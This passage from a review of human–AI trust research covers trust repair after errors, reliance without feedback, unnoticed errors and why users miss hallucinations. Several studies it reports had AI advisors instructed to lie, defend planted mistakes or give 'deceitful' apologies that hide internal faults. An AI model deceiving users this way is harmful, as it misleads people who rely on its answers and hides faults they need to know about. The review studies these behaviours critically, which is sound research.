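The recovery percentages depend on the starting point. Trust was 65.3 before anybody had worked with the robot, so by that measure trust recovered completely after the first task's apology. Naderi and colleagues compare trust after the apology with its peak just after a success, which makes the recovery look smaller. They had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the shock of the failure wore off.

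The apology improved the robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. Ratings of warmth, such as how friendly and pleasant the robot was, returned to the high 70s after the first apology, while ratings of competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This makes sense, because an apology is some evidence of how a robot treats people but very little evidence of whether it can count bricks. A single trust score combines warmth and competence, so it can rise even when users still doubt that the robot will do the job.

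### What explanations add

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations repair trust better than silence, as they should if they give users real information about an error. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave three rounds of simulated financial advice to 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds. The advice in the first round was good. In the second, about two thirds of the participants learned that a recommended fund had lost money. Half of these then read an explanation that covered, for example, a decline in biotech shares and the danger of concentrating investments.

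Trust in the advisor ended at nearly the same level with or without an explanation. It rose from 4.50 out of 7 in the first round to 4.75 in the third in the group given an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 in the group without one. Trust also rose among people who had seen no error.

Han and Ko conclude that explanations helped, because the two groups' trust followed significantly different paths over the three rounds. But the groups were close in the first and third rounds, so the difference must come mostly from the second. According to their description of the procedure, in that round people rated their trust before they read the explanation. One of the paper's published reviewers also notes that the explanation may not have mattered in the third round. Half of the participants believed that their advisor was a human expert, but this made no significant difference to how trust changed.

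Webb and colleagues found a clearer benefit from an explanation, but after a refusal to help rather than an error. In their firefighting game, a robot declined to help the player for 30 seconds. Half of the 38 players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help somebody leave the building first. On a ten-point scale, trust fell about equally at first, from 7.95 to 4.74 with the explanation and from 8.11 to 4.26 without it. By the end of the game, it had returned to 7.89 with the explanation but only to 6.21 without it.

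These players had reason to regain their trust because the explanation showed that the robot had been right to refuse, which an explanation of a real mistake can't show. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because the explanation was compared with a curt reply, "I'm busy", rather than with no reply. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 without it.

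Explanations also helped in a simulated online shop. *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) had 357 people talk to a customer-service chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologized, explained its particular response, or offered options showing what would have led to a different one than when it attempted no repair. Asking the customer questions did not raise trust. Overall, human-like repairs such as apologies worked about as well as the more technical ones.

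Simply admitting a mistake may account for some of these benefits. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model chat assistant. They trusted the assistant more if it acknowledged its mistakes than if it attempted no repair, and early acknowledgement tended to work better. An admission can also alert users to an error they would otherwise have missed.

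### Repaired ratings and repaired reliance

Most of these results are ratings of trust, not measures of reliance. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people accepted each of the AI's answers, but compared the messages only by their effect on rated trust. Han and Ko asked whether people intended to keep using the advisor. So neither experiment shows that a repair made people follow more advice.

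Konopka and Wiesche measured both rated trust and continued use in an experiment with 261 people, published in 2026 as *Explainability in AI*. According to TU Dortmund, human-like repairs and explanations restored rated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after an explanation.

Experiments published in *AI & Society* in 2026 found a different split. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, participants received estimates from an AI or a human expert that were accurate at first and then badly wrong. Some tasks had an objective answer, such as a weight, and others were matters of taste, such as how attractive something was. After the errors, the advisor gave no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that blamed either its own limitations or an outside cause. The researchers measured how much weight participants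 gave the advice and how confident they were in it, before and after.

A simple apology from the AI restored neither people's reliance on its advice (measured as weight of advice) nor their confidence in it. After an error and an apology, weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human, so people were less forgiving of the AI. On objective tasks, an AI apology that blamed an outside cause restored weight of advice better than one that blamed the AI itself. Adding a cause made no significant difference to confidence, so people resumed relying on the AI apparently without regaining confidence in it.

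The two explanations were similar despite their labels. The AI's "own limitation" was that it did not yet support certain features of an image, and the "outside cause" was that the information fed into it had not included similar images. For a system that learns from data, both could describe the same fault, and either should make a user equally careful with unusual images. If people relied on the AI more after the second explanation, they were responding to what was blamed, which is little help in predicting whether the next estimate will be right.

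Naderi and colleagues asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance. After one failure and apology, 90% said yes, compared with 63% after two. Rated trust fell much less and was only about four points lower after the second task than after the first. The second answer was only a statement of willingness, however, since it came at the end of the session.

### When a repair makes calibration worse

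All of these experiments measure success by a rise in trust. But an apology doesn't make a system more accurate. If a user's trust already matched the system's reliability after an error, raising it makes the user trust the system too much. A repair helps only if the user's trust had fallen too far, and even then it can raise it too much.

The table shows a repair that always adds 15 points to trust. It assumes that trust and reliability can be put on the same scale from 0 to 100, which ordinary questionnaires don't allow.

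| Reliability | Trust after the error | Trust after the repair | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| 80 | 75 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 95 | 0 | 15 |
| 60 | 60 | 75 | 0 | 15 |

A repair improves calibration only if trust was too low by more than half of what the repair adds. If trust is g points too low and a repair raises it by r points, the remaining gap is the difference between g and r, which is smaller than g only if r is less than 2g.

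An apology can affect a person's decisions more than her trust ratings. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own and uses an AI only while her trust in it is above 0.60. An error lowers her trust to 0.55, so she stops using the AI, and an apology raises it to 0.65, so she starts again. That 0.10 rise in trust gives her 20 more correct answers in every 100 if the AI is still right 80% of the time, but 10 fewer if the error was the first sign of a lasting drop to 50%.

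By this standard, Pareek and colleagues' results are hard to judge. The AI was right 80% of the time in both the first and third phases, so if trust was well calibrated after the first, it ended too high among users who were told of an update and too low among those who were told nothing. But users who have seen an AI's accuracy collapse may reasonably worry that it will happen again. Lower trust than at the start could then be correct, unless there is good reason to believe that the update fixed the problem. The experiment shows that the message raised trust, but not whether the increase was justified.

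*When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026) reviews 62 studies of broken trust in technology and calls the final stage "recalibrated" trust. Recalibrated trust is a better goal than restored trust, because trust should sometimes stay low. To test for recalibration, an experiment would have to give the same apology, explanation or update announcement to users of a system that has recovered and users of one that hasn't, then check whether only the first group relied on their system more.

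An explanation can improve decisions without raising trust if it helps users identify which outputs to doubt. Suppose an AI classifies 100 images, of which 25 are blurry. It gets 70 of the 75 clear images right but only 10 of the blurry ones, for a total of 80. If a person who correctly classifies 60% of either kind doesn't know where the AI fails, she would do best to follow it every time. If she learns from an explanation that blur caused the error, she can judge the blurry images herself and get 15 of them right, raising the total to 85. Her trust in the AI on blurry images should fall, so a study that measured only whether trust rose might count the explanation as a failure.

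An explanation helps users avoid the next error only if it is true. OwnYourAI's summary mentions that "deceitful" apologies, which blame outside causes for an internal fault, might be permissible in some settings, such as keeping users of a navigation aid calm. Such an apology could restore reliance while hiding the fault that users need to know about.

Even an apology that contains no information may help by persuading a user who has abandoned a good system to try it again. If the apology raises the user's trust too much, further errors can lower it, provided the user notices them. One participant in Pareek and colleagues' study trusted the AI again after it apologized, then lost that trust when it misidentified a cow. The same participant would probably not have noticed a mistake about a markhor, a less familiar wild goat.

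## How people judge an AI when nothing tells them it was wrong

An AI can be wrong every time and keep most of its influence if its users never learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed hard questions with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers varied how often the advisor had been right and whether people found out.

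Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It goes down.) In the first experiment, people got 49% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and the language model's instructions allowed it to lie.

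To give the advisor a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. This time the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a false answer. About half of these students saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation.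 In the fourth experiment, 263 adults discussed questions with either a language model or another participant, and all saw the correct answers.

People sometimes change their minds without good advice. Jones and colleagues assume that someone who is guessing would switch half the time and someone who is certain would never switch, which gives an expected switching rate of (1 − confidence) ÷ 2. The table shows how often people switched on the fifth question and the rate this formula gives for their average confidence.

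| Experiment and advisor | Correct answers shown | Chance | Advisor always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 40% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 39% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 3% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 3% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 3% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 3% | 19% | – | 16% |
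| 4: AI | Yes | 5% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human | Yes | 5% | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because feedback was assigned at random. Students who saw the correct answers followed an AI that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Students who did not see the answers followed them 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). With 97 students in the two groups without feedback, the uncertainty is roughly 20 points either way, so a perfect record could still have given the AI an advantage of up to about 10 points, far less than the 46-point advantage with feedback.

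Feedback also made students easier to mislead on this question. When the AI with the previously perfect record argued for something false, it misled 67% of the students who knew about that record but only 38% of those who didn't.

### What people noticed and did not use

Students without feedback still recognized some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they gave up their own answer 83% of the time when the helpful AI contradicted them and 53% of the time when the unhelpful one did. Afterwards, they also said that the helpful AI had been wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for the unhelpful one). Yet both AIs were equally persuasive on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

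Even people with feedback made little use of it when they were unsure. On a two-choice question, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the opposite answer. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of students who had just seen the AI get four out of four wrong switched to its answer when it contradicted them a fifth time. They reported little willingness to follow its advice in real life, rating it 2.5 out of 7.

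The hints show how much of this influence came from argument. Without feedback, a hint with no argument changed 16% to 19% of the answers that students had gotten right and were very confident in, while a conversation changed 38% to 48%. The hint is probably a better baseline than the chance figure of 3%, because some people will reconsider whenever anybody contradicts them. In the first four conversations without feedback, false claims were less persuasive than true ones, but hints showed no such difference. So hearing an argument helped students spot false claims, even though it also made them more likely to accept one.

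Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. A good record made the AI much more persuasive but made no significant difference for human advisors. These humans were a weak comparison, however, because they were ordinary participants, in 48% of cases they had to defend an answer they had themselves rejected, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so it can't show whether people judge human advisors better without feedback.

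Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls more after bad experiences than it rises after good ones. When the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, it persuaded them 83% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. But most of those first arguments were for true answers. In a fairer comparison, where half of the arguments were false at both points, the AI's success rate rose from 74% at the start to 90% after a perfect record. The rise is only just significant (p = 0.041), but it suggests that people can gain trust as well as lose it.

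The experiments differ from everyday use in ways that could exaggerate the AI's influence. The AI was instructed to persuade, whereas a chatbot that hallucinates usually isn't arguing for a position. The questions were ones that people tend to get wrong, participants weren't paid for correct answers, and conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Participants also had only five conversations, all in one sitting. On the other hand, few real chatbots are wrong every time, and one that errs only occasionally should be harder to catch.

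Users can also fail to notice when an AI suddenly gets worse. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round of one condition, a deceptive AI silently replaced the normal one. When people answered without having watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to around 20%, but their confidence stayed as high as before. Such answers made up 45% of the total for short videos and 60% for long ones.

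### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Without feedback, people can still compare an AI's answers with their own. Jones and colleagues made this comparison useless in the first four conversations by picking two questions that the student had confidently answered correctly and two that the student had confidently answered incorrectly. The AI that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and contradicted the other two. The AI that was always wrong did the reverse. Both AIs therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, always on questions the student felt sure about. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed the information people normally use.

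People can learn from agreement when it carries information. In the first experiment of *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard one of four recorded advisors, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. The more accurate advisors had more influence, and telling people whether their final answers were right made no significant difference. The groups with and without feedback had only 23 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also heard each advisor about 100 times, while the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had only four conversations to learn from.

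How much agreement reveals depends on how good the user is. If a user is right with probability a, an AI is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, then on two-choice questions they agree with probability

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A user and an AI agree when both are right or, on questions with two possible answers, when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, each extra point of AI accuracy adds 2a − 1 points of agreement, where a is the user's own accuracy. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate AI on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, which is easy to miss in a few dozen questions. Even a perfect AI would agree with this user only 70% of the time, so counting agreements can't show that an AI is better than its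 user.

Users can compare the AIs better if they count only the questions where they feel sure of their own answer. If they are right on 95% of those, the two AIs will agree with them on 77% and 59%, and most of the real difference is visible again. This works only if feeling sure is a good sign of being right. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. At that rate, the two AIs would agree with users on 53% and 51% of the questions they felt sure about, so users could hardly tell the AIs apart even after many comparisons.

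### How agreement rewards shared mistakes

People do use this method with AI. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Workers made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final one. In the first experiment, 301 people did this for 20 cases. In a pilot study, most people had felt sure about these cases and had given the same answer. That answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6.

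Three groups each saw a different AI, which agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. Each AI was right on 14 of the 20 cases.

| AI's agreement with the majority | Both right | AI corrects the majority | AI wrong, majority right | Both wrong | AI right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Nobody learned which predictions were right. Everyone then judged ten more cases of a kind people tend to feel unsure about, and all three AIs made the same predictions on them. People who had seen the AI with 100% agreement relied on it more than those who had seen the AI with 40% agreement, by about a third of a standard deviation on the agreement fraction and half of one on the switch fraction. They also thought it more accurate, competent and reliable. They did not choose better, because they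 followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The table shows the flaw in judging an AI this way. Someone who shares the majority's views and assumes they are right whenever they feel sure would think the first AI is perfect and the third is worse than a coin flip. But the first AI repeats all six of the majority's mistakes, so it can't correct any of them. In every case, either the third AI or the majority is right, so a person who always knew which to believe could get all 20 right. A person who doesn't know which to believe gains nothing from either AI, but the third at least makes improvement possible. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on AI that shares their biases and too little on AI whose strengths complement their own.

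Pareek and colleagues' participants took a similar shortcut when they judged an AI's names for unfamiliar images by its answers on familiar ones.

Once people learn how accurate an AI has been, its past agreement with them can stop affecting how much they rely on it. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people judged the same cases with AIs that agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of them. After the first 20 cases, people were told that the AI had been right on 50% or 80% of those cases, depending on their group. People relied on the AI more if they were told 80%, and past agreement no longer had a clear effect. If anything, people relied slightly less on an 80% accurate AI that had often agreed with them, but this difference could be due to chance.

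It would make sense to rely more on an accurate AI that often contradicts you, because its accuracy gives you reason to doubt yourself. Suppose you learn that an AI was right on 80% of the cases, and you remember disagreeing with it on half of them. If each question had two choices, you were right against the AI only when it was wrong, which is at most 20% of the cases. Adding the half where you agreed gives at most 70% of the cases on which you were right, and the figure could be as low as 30%. If you had agreed with the AI on 80% of the cases, you would have been right on between 60% and 100%. Lu and Yin propose much the same explanation, but without the arithmetic.

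Lu and Yin's third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. In every group, the AI was right on 10 of 12 cases and agreed with the majority on 8. People relied on the AI less when it contradicted them on cases where they felt sure, but only if they had also felt sure on the cases where it agreed with them. If they had felt unsure on most of the cases where it agreed, being contradicted where they felt sure made no significant difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure about most of a task may not be alarmed enough when an AI contradicts one of the few things they are sure of. This result is less secure than those of the first two experiments, because Lu and Yin had to exclude 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable in how often they had actually agreed with the AI.

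People do not always rely more on an AI that agrees with them. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. During a first round, the AI agreed with each person on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. This had little effect on how much people relied on it in the second round. Without feedback, people who had seen five agreements were more confident in their own predictive ability than those who had seen one, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Nine agreements may have raised confidence a little further. Agreement had no such effect when people received feedback.

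The two studies can be reconciled because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where most people felt unsure. Participants were right on only 45% of those hard cases, so the AI's agreement with them was no evidence that it was accurate. They were right not to rely on it more, though wrong to become more confident in themselves. They also saw a probability for each of the AI's predictions and read in the instructions that these probabilities were well calibrated, so they had something other than agreement to judge it by.

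Feedback made people rely on the AI less in Fogliato and colleagues' study but more in Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments. This may be because Ahn and colleagues' AI was more accurate. It was right about 79% of the time, compared with about 66% for Fogliato and colleagues' AI. Learning how an AI has performed should make people rely more on some AIs and less on others.

### Correct answers that look wrong

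When an AI corrects its users, they can think they have seen it make an error. Even experts make this mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which specialists supplied with their own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.

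Chandra and colleagues initially counted several more of the AI's answers as errors because the answers did not match the experts' solutions. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in those solutions. After the experts corrected the mistakes, the AI's answer was right in every such case.

The physicists discovered this because they were running an evaluation and had good reason to investigate each discrepancy. Someone using an AI for everyday work might conclude that it had failed again. Their trust would then fall after a correct answer, as it would after a real error. None of the models of trust described earlier could distinguish the two cases, because their input is what the user believes happened.

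As an AI improves, correct answers that users mistake for errors become a larger share of all apparent errors. Suppose a user notices half of an AI's real errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then in 100 answers the user will notice 10 real errors and reject 4 correct answers, so 29% of the apparent errors are false. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the user will notice one real error and reject about five correct answers, so more than 80% of the apparent errors are false.

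### The arithmetic of hidden errors

Unnoticed errors have the opposite effect and make an AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI is right with probability p, and its users notice a share d of its errors and count everything else as correct. The AI is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and users notice (1 − p) × d. To them, its accuracy seems to be

apparent accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × d

A less accurate AI can look better than a more accurate one if users notice a smaller share of its errors. If an AI is 90% accurate and its users notice half of its errors, they see 5 errors in 100 answers, so it looks 95% accurate. If another AI is 80% accurate but its users notice only a tenth of its errors, they see 2 in 100, so it looks 98% accurate.

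| True accuracy | All errors noticed | Half noticed | A tenth noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 96% |

A 60% accurate AI whose errors are nearly all hidden looks slightly better than a 95% accurate one whose errors are all obvious. Counting the mistakes one has seen is a reliable way to compare two systems, or two versions of one system, only if mistakes are equally easy to see in both. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% but also makes errors harder to notice, so that users catch a tenth of them instead of half. The number of visible errors then falls from 10 in 100 answers to 1 in 100. Users will think the AI makes a tenth as many errors as before, when it makes half as many. An update can also make an AI less accurate while users see fewer errors.

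The formula can also be used backwards to estimate an AI's accuracy from the errors a user noticed, but the user has to guess what share of the errors they caught. If they noticed one error in 50 answers, the AI is 98% accurate if they caught every error, 96% if they caught half, and 80% if they caught a tenth. More experience with the AI will not show which estimate is right. Noticing 20 errors in 1,000 answers would fit all three equally well, because the user would still be missing the same share of errors.

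In the Beta model, each hidden error counts as a success and raises trust a little. If the user weights successes and failures equally, trust settles at the apparent accuracy, which is 98% for the 80% accurate AI in the example. For trust to settle at the true accuracy, the user would have to give each visible failure extra weight to make up for the hidden ones. Relative to a success, a visible failure would need a weight equal to the apparent accuracy divided by p × d, the true accuracy times the share of errors noticed. That weight is about 2.1 (0.95 ÷ 0.45) for the 90% accurate AI with half of its errors noticed, and about 12 (0.98 ÷ 0.08) for the 80% accurate AI with a tenth noticed.

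Overreacting to errors may therefore be less irrational than it seems in experiments where people learn about every error. The error weights of 1.4 to 2 that fit Yang and colleagues' results would be nearly right for a 90% accurate AI whose users learn about half of its errors, but far too small for an AI whose users learn about only one in ten.

The formula assumes that users count every answer as correct unless they notice an error, but they can instead count only the answers they have checked. Suppose a user reliably checks 10 randomly chosen answers out of 100 from an 80% accurate AI. On average she will find two errors. If she divides these by all 100 answers, the AI looks 98% accurate, but if she divides them by the 10 she checked, she gets the correct figure of 80%. With only 10 checks the estimate is rough, and she could easily find no errors or four. The estimate also depends on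 choosing the answers at random. If she checks only those that look odd to her, she learns how often they are wrong but nothing about the plausible ones.

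## Why users miss hallucinations and other plausible errors

A wrong answer keeps its influence unless a user suspects it, checks it, finds the mistake and acts on what they found. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide this process into three steps: skepticism (recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking), verification and reliance.

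Users may doubt an answer if it looks implausible or contradicts something they know. A convincing hallucination offers no such clue, because it can be as fluent and confident as a correct answer. Users may also be skeptical because they know that AI often gets certain kinds of content wrong, such as numbers, policy terms or citations. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows how much this knowledge helps. People seldom question whether something is true unless prompted, and a user who wants to rebook a flight is focused on that task.

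Users can miss a mistake because they never check the answer or because their check doesn't catch it. In a case against Air Canada, the airline's chatbot had given a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Some people also doubt an answer and use it anyway, while others reject an answer without having found anything wrong.

Users can miss most of an AI's errors even if they succeed more often than not at each step of catching them. Suppose they doubt 60% of its wrong answers, check 60% of the ones they doubt, find the mistake in 60% of those they check, and reject 90% of the answers they know to be wrong. They would catch only 19% of the errors this way (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9). If they doubted every wrong answer, they would still catch only 32%.

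When people in an experiment accept a wrong answer, it is usually unclear whether they never doubted it or checked it badly. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, all of which cover reliance. Six also cover verification and two cover skepticism, but none covers all three.

### Who checks, and what they find

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answer to each, three of which were wrong. For example, the chatbot might say that Venezuela, rather than Colombia, has the greatest plant biodiversity in South America after Brazil. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

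Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked everything because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw a reason to check.

Choosing which answers to check without considering what they say is an inefficient way to find errors. If 20 out of 100 answers are wrong and a person checks 30 this way, she will on average check only six of the wrong ones. Checking everything is hardly realistic either, since Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

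People who checked by consulting another AI answered more accurately, but those who searched the web did not. A second AI may help less in everyday use, because two AIs trained on similar data may make the same mistake. In this study, the researchers had planted the wrong answers, so there was no particular reason for another AI to repeat them. Yazan and colleagues also describe five earlier experiments on false news in which searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

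### Conversational, warm and polite chatbots

An answer's style can affect whether users doubt it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a prepared set and received false information, written in a more or less conversational style. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Each of the eight combinations of style and tool had about 60 people.

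People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This was true even of absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). When checking was optional, more than half of the participants did not check, although it took one click and the subject was health. Trust fell only among those who did.

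People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, which would exaggerate the tool's effect in the optional group. The required click avoids this problem. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as good as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones.

It is also unclear why style affects trust. In the journal version, Liao and Sundar write that a conversational style keeps people from thinking of the AI as a mere machine that lacks judgement. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they attributed the added trust to social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody.

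Yazan and colleagues also varied style, and found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. But in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had participants take a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones, and found that politeness made people less susceptible to the hallucinations. These results may all be right, because politeness, warmth and a conversational manner are different things, but together they show that pleasant chatbots don't always mislead people more.

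Readers also depend more on style when the content is hard to judge. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also mixed up criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance. Unlike ordinary users, they had been asked to look for faults.

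### What people do with planted mistakes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting while 77 people worked with a chatbot. The participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers instructed the chatbot to make plausible mistakes and to defend them when challenged. For example, it ranked two litres of 180-proof liquor first for desert survival, while experts ranked it 14th. Participants' rankings were worse with the chatbot than without it.

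While planning the trip, the people who kept the most planted mistakes copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, so some of them already had an answer in mind to compare with the chatbot's. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then placed the items themselves, while people who relied on it more went back to it for each item.

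Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured overreliance. In the summary and the trip plan, they counted the planted mistakes left in the final text, and anyone who pastes whole paragraphs will keep more of those. We also can't infer causation from the logs, because someone running out of time may both paste more and read less.

Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted its answer. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", a sound objection to a ranking that put a box of matches third. Another participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." These people were skeptical, but they took their doubts to the system that had made the mistake, and it could justify the wrong answer as easily as it had produced it.

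Liu and colleagues suggest that such users noticed a problem but failed to look for outside sources. That criticism is a little unfair, because the ranking task required participants to work without outside information. Their only alternative to the chatbot was their own judgement, which was correct about the matches.

### Whether expertise protects

Experts should find it easier to doubt and check a wrong answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether they then correct it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's work in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. They also saw a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which a fair mark was 8, and the rest saw work with only one, for which a fair mark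 was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the proposed mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. The teachers' average errors were between 46% and 64% of that, even though the screen showed which answers were right. Most of this error has nothing to do with AI, since teachers also stayed too close to a colleague's mark. Some teachers may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8, or been glad to leave a weak student with a 5.

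The AI label made a smaller difference. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 0.30 points (22%) further from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as coming from an AI, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points (14%). When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

Goulas and colleagues believe that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they considered the AI competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these teachers and the others were uncertain, but nothing in the results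 suggests that confidence with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

Experts can therefore catch errors but don't always do so. In the experiment described earlier, wrong AI advice sometimes led pathologists to give up a correct assessment. Lawyers know how to look up a case, yet Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings with citations that an AI had invented. Understanding chatbots may also help people catch errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who understood chatbots better answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong.

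### How steady reliability reduces checking

People may also stop checking because they have rarely found errors when they did. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993, calling it complacency, and concluded that steady reliability makes people monitor automation less. A typical case is a pilot who trusts the autopilot so much that he doesn't watch it.

Checking less can be sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a user spends an average of 25 minutes checking for each error she finds. If it is right 98% of the time, she spends more than four hours. Whether she should keep checking depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

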